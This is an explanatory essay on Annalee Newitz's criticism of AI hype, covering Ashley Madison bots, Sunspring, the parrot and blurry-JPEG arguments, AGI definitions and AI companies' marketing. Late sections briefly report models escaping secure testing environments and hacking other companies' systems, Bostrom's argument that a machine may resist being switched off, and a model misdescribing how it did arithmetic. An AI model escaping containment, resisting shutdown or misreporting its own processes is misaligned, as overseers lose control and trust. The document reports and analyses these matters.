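# Annalee Newitz on AI hype and generative AI

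## Who is Annalee Newitz, and what did they say about AI before ChatGPT?

Annalee Newitz (born 1969) is an American science journalist and science fiction writer who regularly criticizes AI hype, meaning claims about what AI can or will do that go beyond the evidence. Newitz, who uses they/them pronouns, earned a doctorate in English and American studies at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1998 and then moved into journalism. They wrote a weekly technology column for nine years and worked as a policy analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In 2008 they founded io9, a blog about science and science fiction, and in 2015 they became editor-in-chief of its sister site Gizmodo. At the end of that year they joined the technology site Ars Technica as tech culture editor.

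Many of Newitz's later statements about AI come from their monthly column in New Scientist, which Science Friday lists among their current work, and from *Our Opinions Are Correct*, a podcast about science fiction that Newitz and the novelist Charlie Jane Anders launched in March 2018. Newitz also writes novels about robots. *Autonomous* (2017) and *The Terraformers* (2023) share a timeline in which robots have what Newitz, according to Alta Journal, calls "human-equivalent intelligence" and have won some civil rights. The novella *Automatic Noodle* (2025) broadly fits the same timeline.

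### Basic terms

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or code after training on large collections of examples. A large language model (LLM) is the kind that produces text. OpenAI built ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022, on an LLM. An LLM starts as a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a passage from a huge body of text, the program assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next, and repeats this across an enormous number of passages. Developers usually then train the program on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it follows instructions rather than just continuing a text.

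Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term. OpenAI defines it by performance at economically valuable work. Newitz usually means a human-equivalent mind, as they explain in *Robot Futures with Annalee Newitz* (Worthington, 2026). A program could therefore meet OpenAI's definition while nobody knew whether it met Newitz's.

### Fake women at Ashley Madison

While Newitz ran io9, the site published *Why the Singularity isn't going to happen*, which compares belief in the Singularity (a future moment when AI and atom-scale machines transform civilisation) to belief in Heaven. The essay argues that new technologies solve some problems and create others that nobody planned for. Its main example is penicillin, which cured many diseases but left doctors facing bacteria that had mutated to resist it.

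Newitz's best-known reporting on software that passed for people dates from 2015. That August, the hacker group Impact Team released data stolen from Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. In a first analysis, published in Gizmodo on 26 August, Newitz estimated that about 12,000 of the 5.5 million female profiles belonged to active women. In a passage that the technology blogger John Gruber (2015) quoted, they compared the site to a future in which an engineer had replaced all women with "badly-designed robots".

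The next day's instalment, Gizmodo's *The Fembots Of Ashley Madison*, drew on internal company emails. Employees and outside contractors had written fake profiles, which the company called "angels", for countries around the world. Quality control was fairly strict. In 2012 one employee told another not to reuse a photograph even in a different state, since members who travelled might spot the duplicate. The chief executive, Noel Biderman, wanted software to write the profiles, but in June 2013 he complained to staff that the attempt to automate them had failed. People continued to write them by hand.

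Newitz's estimate of 12,000 active women was wrong. On 31 August the company said in a statement, reported by Fortune (2015), that a journalist had misunderstood the fields in the leaked data. Newitz conceded the point the same day in Gizmodo's *Ashley Madison Code Shows More Women, and More Bots*. They had read three columns in the database as a record of when members last checked messages or chatted. Two readers who had studied the site's source code showed that the columns recorded when a bot had last contacted the member. The leak contained no record of human activity, so it could not support any count of active women. Gizmodo added an editor's note to the earlier article.

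But the corrected reading made the evidence about bots much stronger. Bots had sent mail to 20 million of the site's 31 million men and opened chats with about 11 million. The database marked 70,572 accounts as "hosts" for bots, and 70,529 of those were female. A program that the engineers called an "engager" took over a dormant fake profile and sent a male member an opener from a short list, such as "anybody home? lol". Many of the openers were variations on "hi" and "hello". A man who wanted to answer had to buy credits.

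Salon (2015) placed these programs only a step or two above Eliza, a chatbot from the 1960s, but they made money. In July 2016, after an audit by Ernst & Young, the company confirmed that it had used bots and said it had stopped by late 2015. Fortune (2016) described the bots as more or less the site's sales force and credited Newitz with uncovering internal documents that tied 80% of first purchases to the bots. The audit reported a ratio of five men to every woman, but that ratio doesn't show how many of the women were active.

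The case is good evidence that a company can profit from very crude software posing as people, provided that it hides the automation and charges for the reply. It is weak evidence of what more capable software can do. The company's one real bottleneck was writing thousands of believable profiles in many languages, which a language model can now do at almost no cost. In a 2024 New Scientist column, *What everyone gets wrong about the 2015 Ashley Madison scandal*, Newitz wrote that people were answering AI-made images and posts on social media as if a person had made them, and that it was as if "the whole world has become the Ashley Madison of 2015".

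### A screenplay by a neural network

Newitz's fullest early treatment of machine-written text is a 2016 Ars Technica article about *Sunspring*, a short science fiction film. Director Oscar Sharp shot it for a 48-hour film contest from a script generated by a neural network. Ross Goodwin, an AI researcher at New York University, had trained the network on dozens of science fiction screenplays he found online, mostly from the 1980s and 1990s.

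The article explains that the network learned which letters tend to follow one another, and from there which words and phrases tend to occur together. It was a long short-term memory network, which can use much longer strings of letters than the older statistical method Goodwin had used for poetry. It couldn't handle proper names because they are too unpredictable, so Goodwin replaced the characters' names with single letters. The resulting script was laid out like a screenplay but made very little sense. For example, one stage direction had a character standing in the stars and sitting on the floor at the same time.

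Today's language models have a different design and train on far more text, but they still work by predicting what comes next. Newitz could therefore explain the basic principle six years before ChatGPT.

Newitz had a mixed view of the result. They wrote that the network was good at producing original sentences and did more than cut and paste from its sources. That is slightly at odds with the later term "stochastic parrots", which critics used in a 2021 paper for language models, programs they saw as recombining text without understanding it. But the article also reports at length the filmmakers' doubt that a program which draws only on other people's writing can have a voice of its own. Newitz placed the program "somewhere in between author and tool, writer and regurgitator". Newitz also noticed that everyone in the conversation, themselves included, kept switching between "he" and "it"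 when talking about the program.

The tone is playful throughout. Newitz asked the program whether it wanted to join the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, and joked that its reply put it on the side of human writers, "at least for now". Newitz does not discuss lost work in the piece, or consent from the screenwriters whose scripts Goodwin had used. The piece's only criticism of the training data is that it was unbalanced. For instance, it included every script of *The X-Files*, so for a while the program kept producing conversations between that show's two leads.

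### Robots as property in *Autonomous*

Newitz's first novel, published in September 2017, is set in 2144. Its robots have feelings and desires, and they have owners. Newitz explained the legal arrangement in 2018 on physicist Sean Carroll's podcast. A manufacturer may hold a new robot in indenture for up to ten years to recover the cost of making it. If the robot survives that long, it receives an "autonomy key" and may live as it likes. The system has spread to humans, who can sell themselves for a set period if they cannot afford the fees cities charge for the right to live and work there. Newitz told Carroll the book was about how a society might reinvent slavery under politer names.

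The plot follows Paladin, a combat robot that helps a human agent named Eliasz hunt a pirate who copies patented medicines. Paladin's owner keeps the backup of the robot's mind. Every indentured robot knows that it runs programs designed to make it loyal, which it cannot inspect. In a passage quoted in Bureau42's *Novel Review*, Paladin wonders whether these programs cause the robot's attachment to Eliasz. The autonomy key gives a robot what Newitz, in Lightspeed's 2017 interview *Annalee Newitz*, called root access to its own consciousness, which lets the robot examine its programs, alter them and change its mind.

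Much of the book is about what humans wrongly assume about robots. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2018) considered the gap between being a bot and how people imagine bots one of its most original touches. Med, a free robot, works in a laboratory with humans. Newitz told Lightspeed that Med's colleagues had probably asked her repeatedly whether opinions she formed with programs count. Newitz regarded such questions as a form of everyday prejudice.

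Newitz told the same magazine that the idea came from an open letter on AI by "Elon Musk and his friends", which Newitz took as a proposal to control an AI's "every move and thought". That paraphrase is hostile, since the well-known open letter that Musk signed in January 2015 called for research into making AI systems reliable and beneficial. Newitz began the novel in 2010, so the letter can only have shaped later drafts. This is plausible, because Newitz told Carroll that Paladin changed more than any other character in the main revision.

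Newitz told Lightspeed that they did not believe anyone could develop human-equivalent AI within a hundred years, because "we barely understand our own brains", though they would not rule it out. A year later they told Carroll that their novel had a "fantasy at the heart of it", namely that strong AI (their term there for a human-equivalent machine) simply exists and nobody asks how. Newitz argued that researchers could hardly set out to copy intelligence when they had no agreed account of it even in humans.

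Newitz made several other points in these two interviews:

- Bias comes from data. Citing the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, Newitz said in 2017 that "an algorithm is only as good as its dataset", and that a dataset made by people will be full of their prejudices.
- Intelligence comes in many kinds. In 2018 Newitz called it an ecosystem, and thought that a human-equivalent AI might be so unlike Paladin that people would struggle to relate to it.
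- A mind that could not modify itself would resemble a person whom others had abused and never allowed to choose, such as the victim of a cult.
- Newitz did not expect a robot uprising. They expected machine learning to merge gradually into human society, through implants among other things.

Newitz objected to controlling AI but doubted that AI minds were near. These views were consistent only because the objection was conditional. If engineers built a person, owning and commanding that person would be slavery. The argument does not apply to a program without a mind, and before 2022 Newitz did not suggest that any existing program had one. Newitz makes the same conditional argument throughout their shorter fiction, including "Drones Don't Kill People" (2014), which is about the birth of a robot civil rights movement.

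### The gap before ChatGPT, and the main statements since

The record of Newitz's early views on language models is thin. After *Sunspring*, there is no well-known comment by Newitz on GPT-3, the OpenAI model that impressed many technology writers in 2020, and no New Scientist column on chatbots from those years that compares with the 2016 article. The radio appearances that WNYC lists for Newitz between 2013 and 2022 include one on Ashley Madison and two on the metaverse, but none has a title about AI-written text. There is barely any record of whether Newitz thought a language model could write well or do useful work, so any claim that they changed their mind after ChatGPT has to rest mainly on their earlier comments about human-equivalent AI, biased data and software posing as people.

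The main later statements are these:

- **March 2023:** an episode of *Our Opinions Are Correct* about AI, with Anders.
- **19 February 2024:** a guest appearance with Anders on *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, the podcast that the linguist Emily M. Bender hosts with Alex Hanna of the DAIR Institute, an AI research group. Newitz called Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics a "recipe for enslavement".
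- **2024:** the New Scientist column on Ashley Madison and AI-made content.
- **June 2025:** an issue of Newitz's newsletter.
- **2025 and 2026:** interviews about *Automatic Noodle*, including the one in Issue 34 of Alta Journal.
- **Mid-2026:** the interview with Worthington for *The Edge*, a podcast from the Berkeley alumni magazine, in which Newitz doubted that large language models would lead to AGI.

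## Why does Newitz say that language models are not minds?

Newitz holds that a language model only continues text according to patterns in its training data, and that this cannot lead to a human-equivalent mind. They made the case most fully in the *Our Opinions Are Correct* episode *Silicon Valley vs. Science Fiction*, about ChatGPT, which they and Anders recorded in February 2023 and released in March. ChatGPT was about three months old, and Microsoft had just added it to its search engine, Bing, where journalists got it to insult them and to argue that vaccines are harmful. Newitz told listeners that ChatGPT was not AGI and was "not even remotely headed toward" becoming AGI. They supported this with three arguments borrowed from other people.

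### Three borrowed arguments

Meredith Whittaker, a former Google AI researcher and now president of the messaging service Signal, told Newitz in an interview that large language models were basically 1980s technology combined with big data. Newitz added that the underlying models "have not really been updated" except with data gathered through surveillance.

This is only partly right. Backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each of a network's numbers after a poor prediction, became popular in 1986. The idea of predicting text is older. In *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists*, James Gleick (2025) traces today's chatbots to a 1950 experiment in which Claude Shannon, the creator of information theory, tested his wife Betty's unconscious knowledge of the statistics of English.

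But the design behind ChatGPT dates from 2017, when eight Google researchers presented the transformer in a paper that e-flux's *Do Androids Dream of AGI?* calls critical to deep learning. Earlier networks, such as the one that wrote *Sunspring*, processed a passage one piece at a time and kept a running summary of it. A transformer compares each piece with all the pieces before it and calculates how much each one should count towards the next prediction. During training it can make these comparisons in parallel, so developers could build much larger models and train them on much more text. Newitz's version leaves this invention out, and in any case we can't judge what a technique can do by its age.

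For the second argument, Newitz said that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and her colleagues had described ChatGPT and related technologies as a "stochastic parrot". The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, came out in March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT, and discusses earlier models such as GPT-3. Much of it is about the problems with large models, including energy use and training data too big for anyone to check. The phrase describes a program that stitches together sequences of words from its training data, according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. Newitz explained "stochastic" as chaotic, but it means governed by probability.

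In a 2020 thought experiment with the linguist Alexander Koller, Bender had already explained why she thought meaning was missing. Weil (2023) retells it in *You Are Not a Parrot*. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and starts to answer in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller concluded that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn what the language is about.

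This story contains two claims. The first is about what "meaning" is, and no test of performance can settle it. The second is a prediction that such a system will fail when given something new, which researchers can test.

The third argument comes from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, whose New Yorker essay *ChatGPT is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023) had appeared that month. A JPEG file saves space by discarding detail from a picture and approximating what is missing. Chiang argued that ChatGPT does the same to the text of the Web, and that it invents facts when it fills the gaps. If it could only quote web pages word for word, people would think it slightly better than a search engine. Its rephrasing "creates the illusion that ChatGPT understands the material".

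Newitz repeated the comparison but left out Chiang's test of it. The most efficient way to compress a huge list of sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and throw the list away. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers well but got much worse with longer ones, so Chiang inferred that it had not found the rules. This was good evidence about GPT-3, which was released in 2020, but not about what later models could learn.

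Newitz concluded, "None of these things suggest artificial general intelligence." That fairly describes the three arguments, but they don't show that language models aren't leading to it. All three are mostly about how people make a model, and a simple training task can still require complicated abilities. For example, a program that has to predict the next line of a proof will do better if it can do some mathematics.

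### Two meanings of AGI

In the same episode Newitz read out OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Newitz found it bland and said that OpenAI was shaping it to fit ChatGPT. But the wording comes from the charter that OpenAI published in April 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT.

Newitz's definition of AGI has shifted a little. In *Robots are obsessed with 1990s web aesthetics* (2025), an issue of their newsletter The Hypothesis, they defined it as "human-equivalent cognition". A year later they told Worthington that it meant a "human equivalent consciousness". Cognition includes remembering, reasoning and planning, all of which researchers can test for, while consciousness means that the system experiences something.

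OpenAI's definition of AGI does not mention consciousness, but in 2023 Newitz said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saw ChatGPT as a step towards "human equivalent consciousness". This attributes Newitz's own meaning of the term to Altman. CJR's *Max Read on What 'AGI Is Coming' Actually Means* (2025) says AGI commonly means a system that can match or exceed humans at any cognitive task. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*, under a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, the only test was whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit.

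What Newitz means by AGI makes their prediction about it hard to check. They told Worthington that AGI was unlikely to emerge from large language models, and then that people might not recognise it if it did. If so, the lack of any sign of AGI so far is weak evidence that it isn't coming.

### What Newitz said in later years

Newitz doubted grand claims about AI just before ChatGPT came out. In a New Scientist column excerpted in *The singularity is officially over* (2022), they wrote that AI "will not usher in a new phase of existence" but will make a few people very rich. Their New Scientist columns add little about how chatbots work. One from around late 2023 is about Indigenous researchers who use AI to teach their languages to a new generation.

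Newitz's newsletter essay *Commodify your intelligence*, which mentions that column, makes a different argument. Newitz objects to the assumption that anyone can measure intelligence objectively, which they trace to the IQ tests of the 1910s. If generative programs are a model of anything human, Newitz writes, they are a model of a "fully exploited knowledge worker" and leave out most of what makes up a person. This argument allows that a program might reproduce part of human intelligence, which the parrot argument does not obviously allow.

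In Gazetteer SF's *Do androids dream of biang biang noodles?*, an interview from about August 2025, around the release of *Automatic Noodle*, Newitz called it "extremely unlikely" that anyone would soon develop a human-equivalent intelligence. Their answer both to people who fear superintelligence and to people who look forward to it was that they didn't really think it would happen. On 4 September 2025, Our Opinions Are Correct re-released the 2023 episode as a summer repeat.

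In KQED's *Language, Landscapes and Robot Minds with Annalee Newitz*, a podcast conversation with the writers Alexis Madrigal and Robin Sloan, Newitz said that language models were "just going along doing sentence completion or whatever" and, crediting Bender, that they really were stochastic parrots. Sloan (2026) announced the conversation on 14 August in *Dream Machines revs up*.

Some people find the models mysterious, and developers say they don't fully understand what happens between a model's inputs and outputs. Newitz replied that no one person understands Windows either, because thousands of engineers worked on it, and that the same is true of a big video game.

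Newitz wondered whether machines handle language so easily because "language is no big deal", and whether something else makes humans special. Drawing on their reporting about archaeology, Newitz said that ancient societies that left writing are often harder to understand than those that didn't, because readers trust the texts. In Rome, for example, the people with power did the writing, and they wrote nasty things about freed slaves and sex workers.

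This is a good warning about written evidence, but it doesn't show that language is simple or that thinking doesn't need it. It also fits badly with the parrot argument, according to which a model only seems to have language. If language is no big deal, the model may well have it, and people were wrong to be so impressed by that. Newitz put forward both ideas in one conversation and did not choose between them.

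### What happens inside a model

The Windows comparison is weaker than it sounds. People wrote every part of Windows, so although no one engineer knows all of it, an engineer who wants to know why a menu behaves oddly can read the code. A language model runs on billions of numbers that were produced by training, not written by people, and researchers have to work out afterwards what they do. For this reason, Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) argued against treating AI as a normal technology like electricity or the internet, calling it "far more unknowable".

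Interpretability researchers, who study what models compute internally, have made some progress. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, traced the steps inside one of the company's smaller models. They built a more readable approximation of the model and used it to find internal signals that seemed to stand for particular concepts. They then changed those signals in the original model to see whether its answer changed.

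In one experiment, researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Signals for Texas became active before the model produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced these signals with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". In another experiment, the model wrote a rhyming couplet. It had "rabbit" active as a possible rhyme before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

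A third experiment bears directly on Chiang's test. Asked to add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the total along one path, worked out the last digit along another, and combined the two to get 95. This relied partly on something like a memorised table of one-digit sums, so Chiang was not entirely wrong. But the model had a working method, whose parts it could reuse in other settings. Researchers have found clearer examples in small networks. *Against LLM Reductionism* notes evidence that small transformers trained only on certain kinds of addition can learn fully general algorithms.

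"Sentence completion" is therefore an accurate name for the first stage of training and for the form of the output, since a model still produces its answer one fragment at a time. But it describes the computation that produces each fragment poorly, and it leaves out a later stage of training, in which a model attempts problems in mathematics and programming and an automatic procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that worked. None of this settles what counts as meaning, because Bender could accept all of these experiments and still say that signals for "Texas" don't refer to Texas.

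### What models can do now

Newitz's claims about what language models can do have aged much worse. In 2023 Newitz described ChatGPT as a chatbot that could write "extremely incorrect essays". They mocked the idea that it might quickly turn into "your philosophy professor who can talk to you about pretty much anything". Current chatbots can discuss almost any subject, often at the level of a specialist, though they still make mistakes.

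The clearest evidence is in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Sloan noted in *The human voice* (2026) that Alpöge had help from AI.

This is hard to reconcile with the picture of a language model as a blurry copy of the Web. No web page contained a proof for the model to blur, and a proof fails if even one step merely sounds right. Alpöge took part in the work, so the proof is not evidence of a machine working alone, but it does show that a model can contribute new and correct reasoning to a problem that had defeated mathematicians for more than 160 years. It also challenges Newitz's suggestion about language, because either skill with language explains a result like this, which would make language a very big deal, or the models are doing more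 than language.

Sloan urged readers to open Alpöge's note announcing the proof because the note was "so clearly and beautifully human", a quality Newitz also values in writing. Sloan also complained of a growing smoothness in the AI companies' own publications.

The gains go well beyond mathematics. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR reported that the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and that this figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Most of the tasks involved software, so the result may not apply to other kinds of work.

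Language models' abilities remain uneven. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* illustrates this with a problem about picking kiwis. When researchers at Apple added the irrelevant detail that five of the kiwis were smaller than average, all the models they tested did substantially worse on problems of this kind. The result supported the parrot view at the time, but those models are now old.

In the KQED conversation, Sloan described a general problem with such examples, which is that people keep naming something machines can't do, and then the machines do it. Sloan's novel *Sourdough* emphasized that robot arms could not crack an egg as gracefully as a cook, and a company in Palo Alto now has arms that crack eggs. An argument that AI is not a mind because it fails at some task stops working once AI can do that task.

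### Whether AGI is near

None of this proves that AGI is close. Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence in machines and humans at the Santa Fe Institute, told National Geographic that "the big debate" is whether chatbots are a step towards the AI of science fiction.

In early 2025, according to Prospect, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo predicted in a scenario called AI 2027 that AI agents would be better than humans at virtually every task within two years. In March 2025, CJR recounted, the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein said that person after person from AI laboratories and government had been predicting that AGI was about to arrive.

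These forecasts don't refute Newitz, who said only that a human-equivalent intelligence was unlikely "anytime soon". Kokotajlo's two-year forecast runs into 2027, and Klein was reporting what insiders expected. The claim that AI is "not even remotely headed toward" AGI is bolder, because it denies any progress toward AGI as well as its early arrival. Under OpenAI's definition of AGI, the progress in mathematics and software counts against that claim.

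If AGI means a conscious mind, neither the forecasts nor the progress settles whether AI will become one. Even if AI outperformed people at their work, that would not show Newitz that such a mind had arrived.

### Consciousness and bodies

Newitz is more cautious about whether language models are conscious than about what they can do. In the KQED interview, they said they were "not convinced" that current language models are people, but that everyone should be thinking about what happens if they turn out to be, partly because the companies would then be selling people. Newitz calls themself a "ruthless anthropomorphizer" who could feel compassion for the microphone in front of them, "although not so much in ChatGPT", but this is a reaction, not an argument.

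People disagree about whether AI is conscious. According to The American Spectator's *How the Author of Jurassic Park Foresaw the Dangers of AI Chatbots* (2026), the biologist Richard Dawkins came to regard Claude as conscious after a detailed exchange with it, and one study found that a third of people agreed AI was conscious. IFLScience's *Can AI Be Conscious?* (2026) advised readers to take such claims "with a mountain of salt".

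Conversation is a weak test here, because models learn from an enormous amount of human writing about inner life and developers train them in how to talk about themselves. When Lindsey and colleagues asked their model how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, but it had not used that method. If a model can be wrong about how it does a sum, its account of its feelings is weak evidence either way. The Riemann proof doesn't help, because nobody knows whether finding a proof requires experience.

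Newitz's remarks about bodies are relevant, although Newitz made them for another purpose. "Data centers are the bodies of these creatures", Newitz told Madrigal and Sloan, objecting that companies present AI as if it came out of thin air while the machinery affects people's lives and the environment somewhere else, usually in a poorer region. Sloan replied that a model's real landscape is language. Newitz answered that the landscape was circuits, wires and electrical current, and told Sloan to stop denying that the model had a body.

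This is a sound point about pollution and power, but it could weaken Newitz's case that language models are not minds. Sceptics often argue that a language model cannot have a mind because it has no body, whereas Newitz treats the data centre as its body. Newitz could reply that a data centre is a body only in the sense that every program needs hardware. In the same interview, they described human consciousness as a thin layer around a set of drives to survive. A data centre has no hunger, and nothing in a model's training requires it to keep the building running. On that view, a model would lack a mind because it has no need to stay alive, a reason that is not part of either the parrot argument or the blurry JPEG comparison.

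## How does Newitz explain the way AI companies describe their products?

Newitz thinks AI companies talk about future minds to sell their current software. In 2023, Newitz argued that the companies borrow their promises from science fiction and that their warnings of catastrophe are also advertising. Later, Newitz focused more on who would own such minds if the companies really were building them, as they claim.

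### Science fiction as marketing

Newitz said in the March 2023 episode of Our Opinions Are Correct that "science fiction is basically part of the hype cycle". Their example was the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks, in which superintelligent AIs called Minds run a far-future civilisation. Nobody lacks anything, and the Minds care for humans roughly as people care for pets. Newitz had looked up which books the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and other powerful people in Silicon Valley recommend, and found several novelists who write in Banks's tradition.

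Newitz then played a clip from 2021 in which Sam Altman told Ezra Klein that computers would provide intelligence "at a marginal cost of zero or very close to it", meaning that each additional unit would cost almost nothing to produce. Newitz called this a "classic post scarcity society" in which everything you want is free. But Altman was talking only about the cost of intelligence, and cheap intelligence would not make other things, such as a flat in San Francisco, free. Newitz said that Altman might not accept the comparison with the Culture.

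Newitz's better point, which they credited to Bender, was that Altman describes a future scenario as if it were already happening and then admits that it is a scenario. Newitz called this a "slippage between maybe and definitely". In a small example from the clip, Altman spoke of a transformative thing "happening in the world" when the best public model was GPT-3. Klein restated the idea as something that would happen as the systems improved, and Altman agreed.

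AI companies' promises are still just as large. The Intercept (2026) quoted Altman on AI's potential to eliminate poverty, solve climate change and cure much human disease, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta on a personal "superintelligence" for users. The historian Jill Lepore, interviewed by Scientific American, also thinks technology leaders read a lot of science fiction and read it badly.

None of this shows that the promises are false. Engineers have built things that novelists imagined first, and a claim that is hype one year can be accurate a few years later. Some of what Altman described in 2021 now exists, as the recent results in mathematics and software show. Newitz ended the 2023 episode with a 2016 remark by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI companies were "trying to bring electricity to Westeros", the war-torn land of *Game of Thrones*. Newitz mocked electricity as a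 "crappy 19th century technology", which is an odd insult because electricity changed almost everything.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, supported Newitz's position on product claims. In February 2023 it warned companies not to exaggerate what their AI products could do, promise without proof that an AI product was better than an ordinary one, or advertise AI in products that had none. Newitz summed this up as "Cut the hype" and added that the agency had not told anyone to stop making a tool that could destroy us all. The guidance did, however, tell companies to consider the foreseeable risks of their products.

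The FTC has since brought cases, including five it announced together in September 2024 under the name Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025 the agency acted against Workado, which had sold a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when it was 53% accurate in testing. The FTC retreated a little in December 2025, when it cancelled its order against Rytr, a writing tool from the 2024 group. These cases all involve products already on sale. Newitz's complaint is mostly about forecasts, and a consumer agency would find it much harder to challenge a forecast that AI will end poverty.

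### Catastrophe as marketing

In the same episode Newitz compared two statements from OpenAI's website. In one, the company hoped that AGI would help humanity to "maximally flourish in the universe". In the other, it noted that some people in the field thought the risks were fictitious, but said it would "operate as if these risks are existential". Newitz had spent a couple of weeks wondering why anyone would promote a new product by saying it might bring the apocalypse, and concluded that "the paranoia is the marketing". In Newitz's account, a product that could destroy the world seems important, the researchers who keep it under control look like saviours, and investors get excited.

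Newitz inferred this from the companies' motives. Newitz offered no sales figures, no testimony from investors and no internal documents of the kind they had used so well against Ashley Madison. The argument makes it plausible that companies gain from talking about catastrophe. It doesn't show that the companies disbelieve what they say, much less that they are wrong, since a company can profit from warning about a real danger.

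The timing also counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Anders read out part of a 2015 blog post by Altman about human intelligence, in which Altman also called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. OpenAI did not yet exist, so Altman had no AI product to promote, though the post may have helped attract money and staff later that year.

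Some insiders report the opposite of what Newitz's theory would predict. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. In a resignation message quoted in Solnit's *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (2026), Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." According to Coxon, many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press and express them in private. This is only one person's account, but if accurate, the public warnings are milder than what these people believe. Some people called the resignation itself a publicity stunt, which Solnit took as a sign of how deeply people distrust the industry.

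Similar warnings come from people with no AI product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, told the same audience that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. Forbes Australia reported both remarks. Earlier that year, Senator Bernie Sanders, a long-standing opponent of corporate power, hosted a panel on AI as an existential threat. *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) treated this as a descent into "doomerism".

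Bender and Hanna have also told KQED that AI's boosters and its doomers are flip sides of the same coin, because both assume the technology is enormously powerful. That fairly describes what the two camps share, but it doesn't show whether their belief is true. There is also more evidence now than there was in 2023. Finn (2026), in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had escaped their secure testing environments and hacked into other companies' systems. These incidents fall far short of ending humanity, but they did happen. Finn's subtitle, "The singularity is near, but the IPO is nearer," shows that he recognized the financial motives too.

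### What Bostrom's book argues

Newitz traces much of Silicon Valley's thinking to *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2023 Newitz retold the book's best-known thought experiment, in which someone at a factory tells a superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as it can, and the machine turns the whole Earth into paperclips. In mid-2026 Newitz told Worthington that the scenario was "literally the dumbest science-fiction story ever" and that it was "not gonna happen".

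Newitz misdescribed the danger in Bostrom's book. They told listeners in 2023 that, in this vision, superintelligent AI "will be born malevolent". Bostrom worries instead that it will be indifferent to people. He argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and that most goals give a machine reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. In the paperclip example, the machine harms people because it can use their atoms, not because it hates them. Newitz's own retelling of the example gets this right, since the machine in it is carrying out an order.

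Anders objected that an intelligent being would never take an order so literally. Bostrom answers in the book that the machine may understand perfectly well what its makers meant, but it pursues the goal they gave it.

Newitz also had Anders read out a passage in which Bostrom asks whether working machine minds would be slaves or paid labourers, and doubts that "anything really hinges on this issue". He imagines a Malthusian state, in which the population of workers grows until wages only just cover survival. A free worker there can afford only the necessities that an owner would provide to a slave. Investors could also copy the most compliant workers until they had "voluntary slaves" who asked for nothing.

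Newitz said that Bostrom presented all this as inevitable and wanted to work out "how to enslave them effectively". The passage does not support that reading. It repeatedly uses "if" and "suppose", and it belongs to a chapter about what might happen if many rival machine minds existed and anyone could copy them cheaply. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom warns against "mind crime", the mistreatment of conscious programs. But Newitz was right that Bostrom compares a slave with a free worker only by income, which leaves out an important difference, what Newitz called being "forced to work against your will".

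The comparison with *The Bell Curve* (1994) is looser. In that book, Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray argued that intelligence is partly inherited and strongly shapes a person's place in society, and that genes probably contribute to differences in average IQ between races. Newitz said *Superintelligence* reminded them of the book, mainly because of a table about choosing embryos for intelligence. Its entries range from picking the best of a few embryos to repeating the selection over many generations in a laboratory, and one reads "intellectual renaissance?". Newitz called the table a "dead giveaway" that Bostrom was really interested in eugenics.

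Choosing embryos for intelligence is eugenics in the broad sense, and both books treat intelligence as measurable and partly heritable. But the table appears in a survey of possible routes to superintelligence, and Bostrom expects machines to go much further than biology. His book makes no argument about race. Newitz also mentioned the "high tech reservations" that Herrnstein and Murray imagined for less intelligent people, but they presented these as a future to fear.

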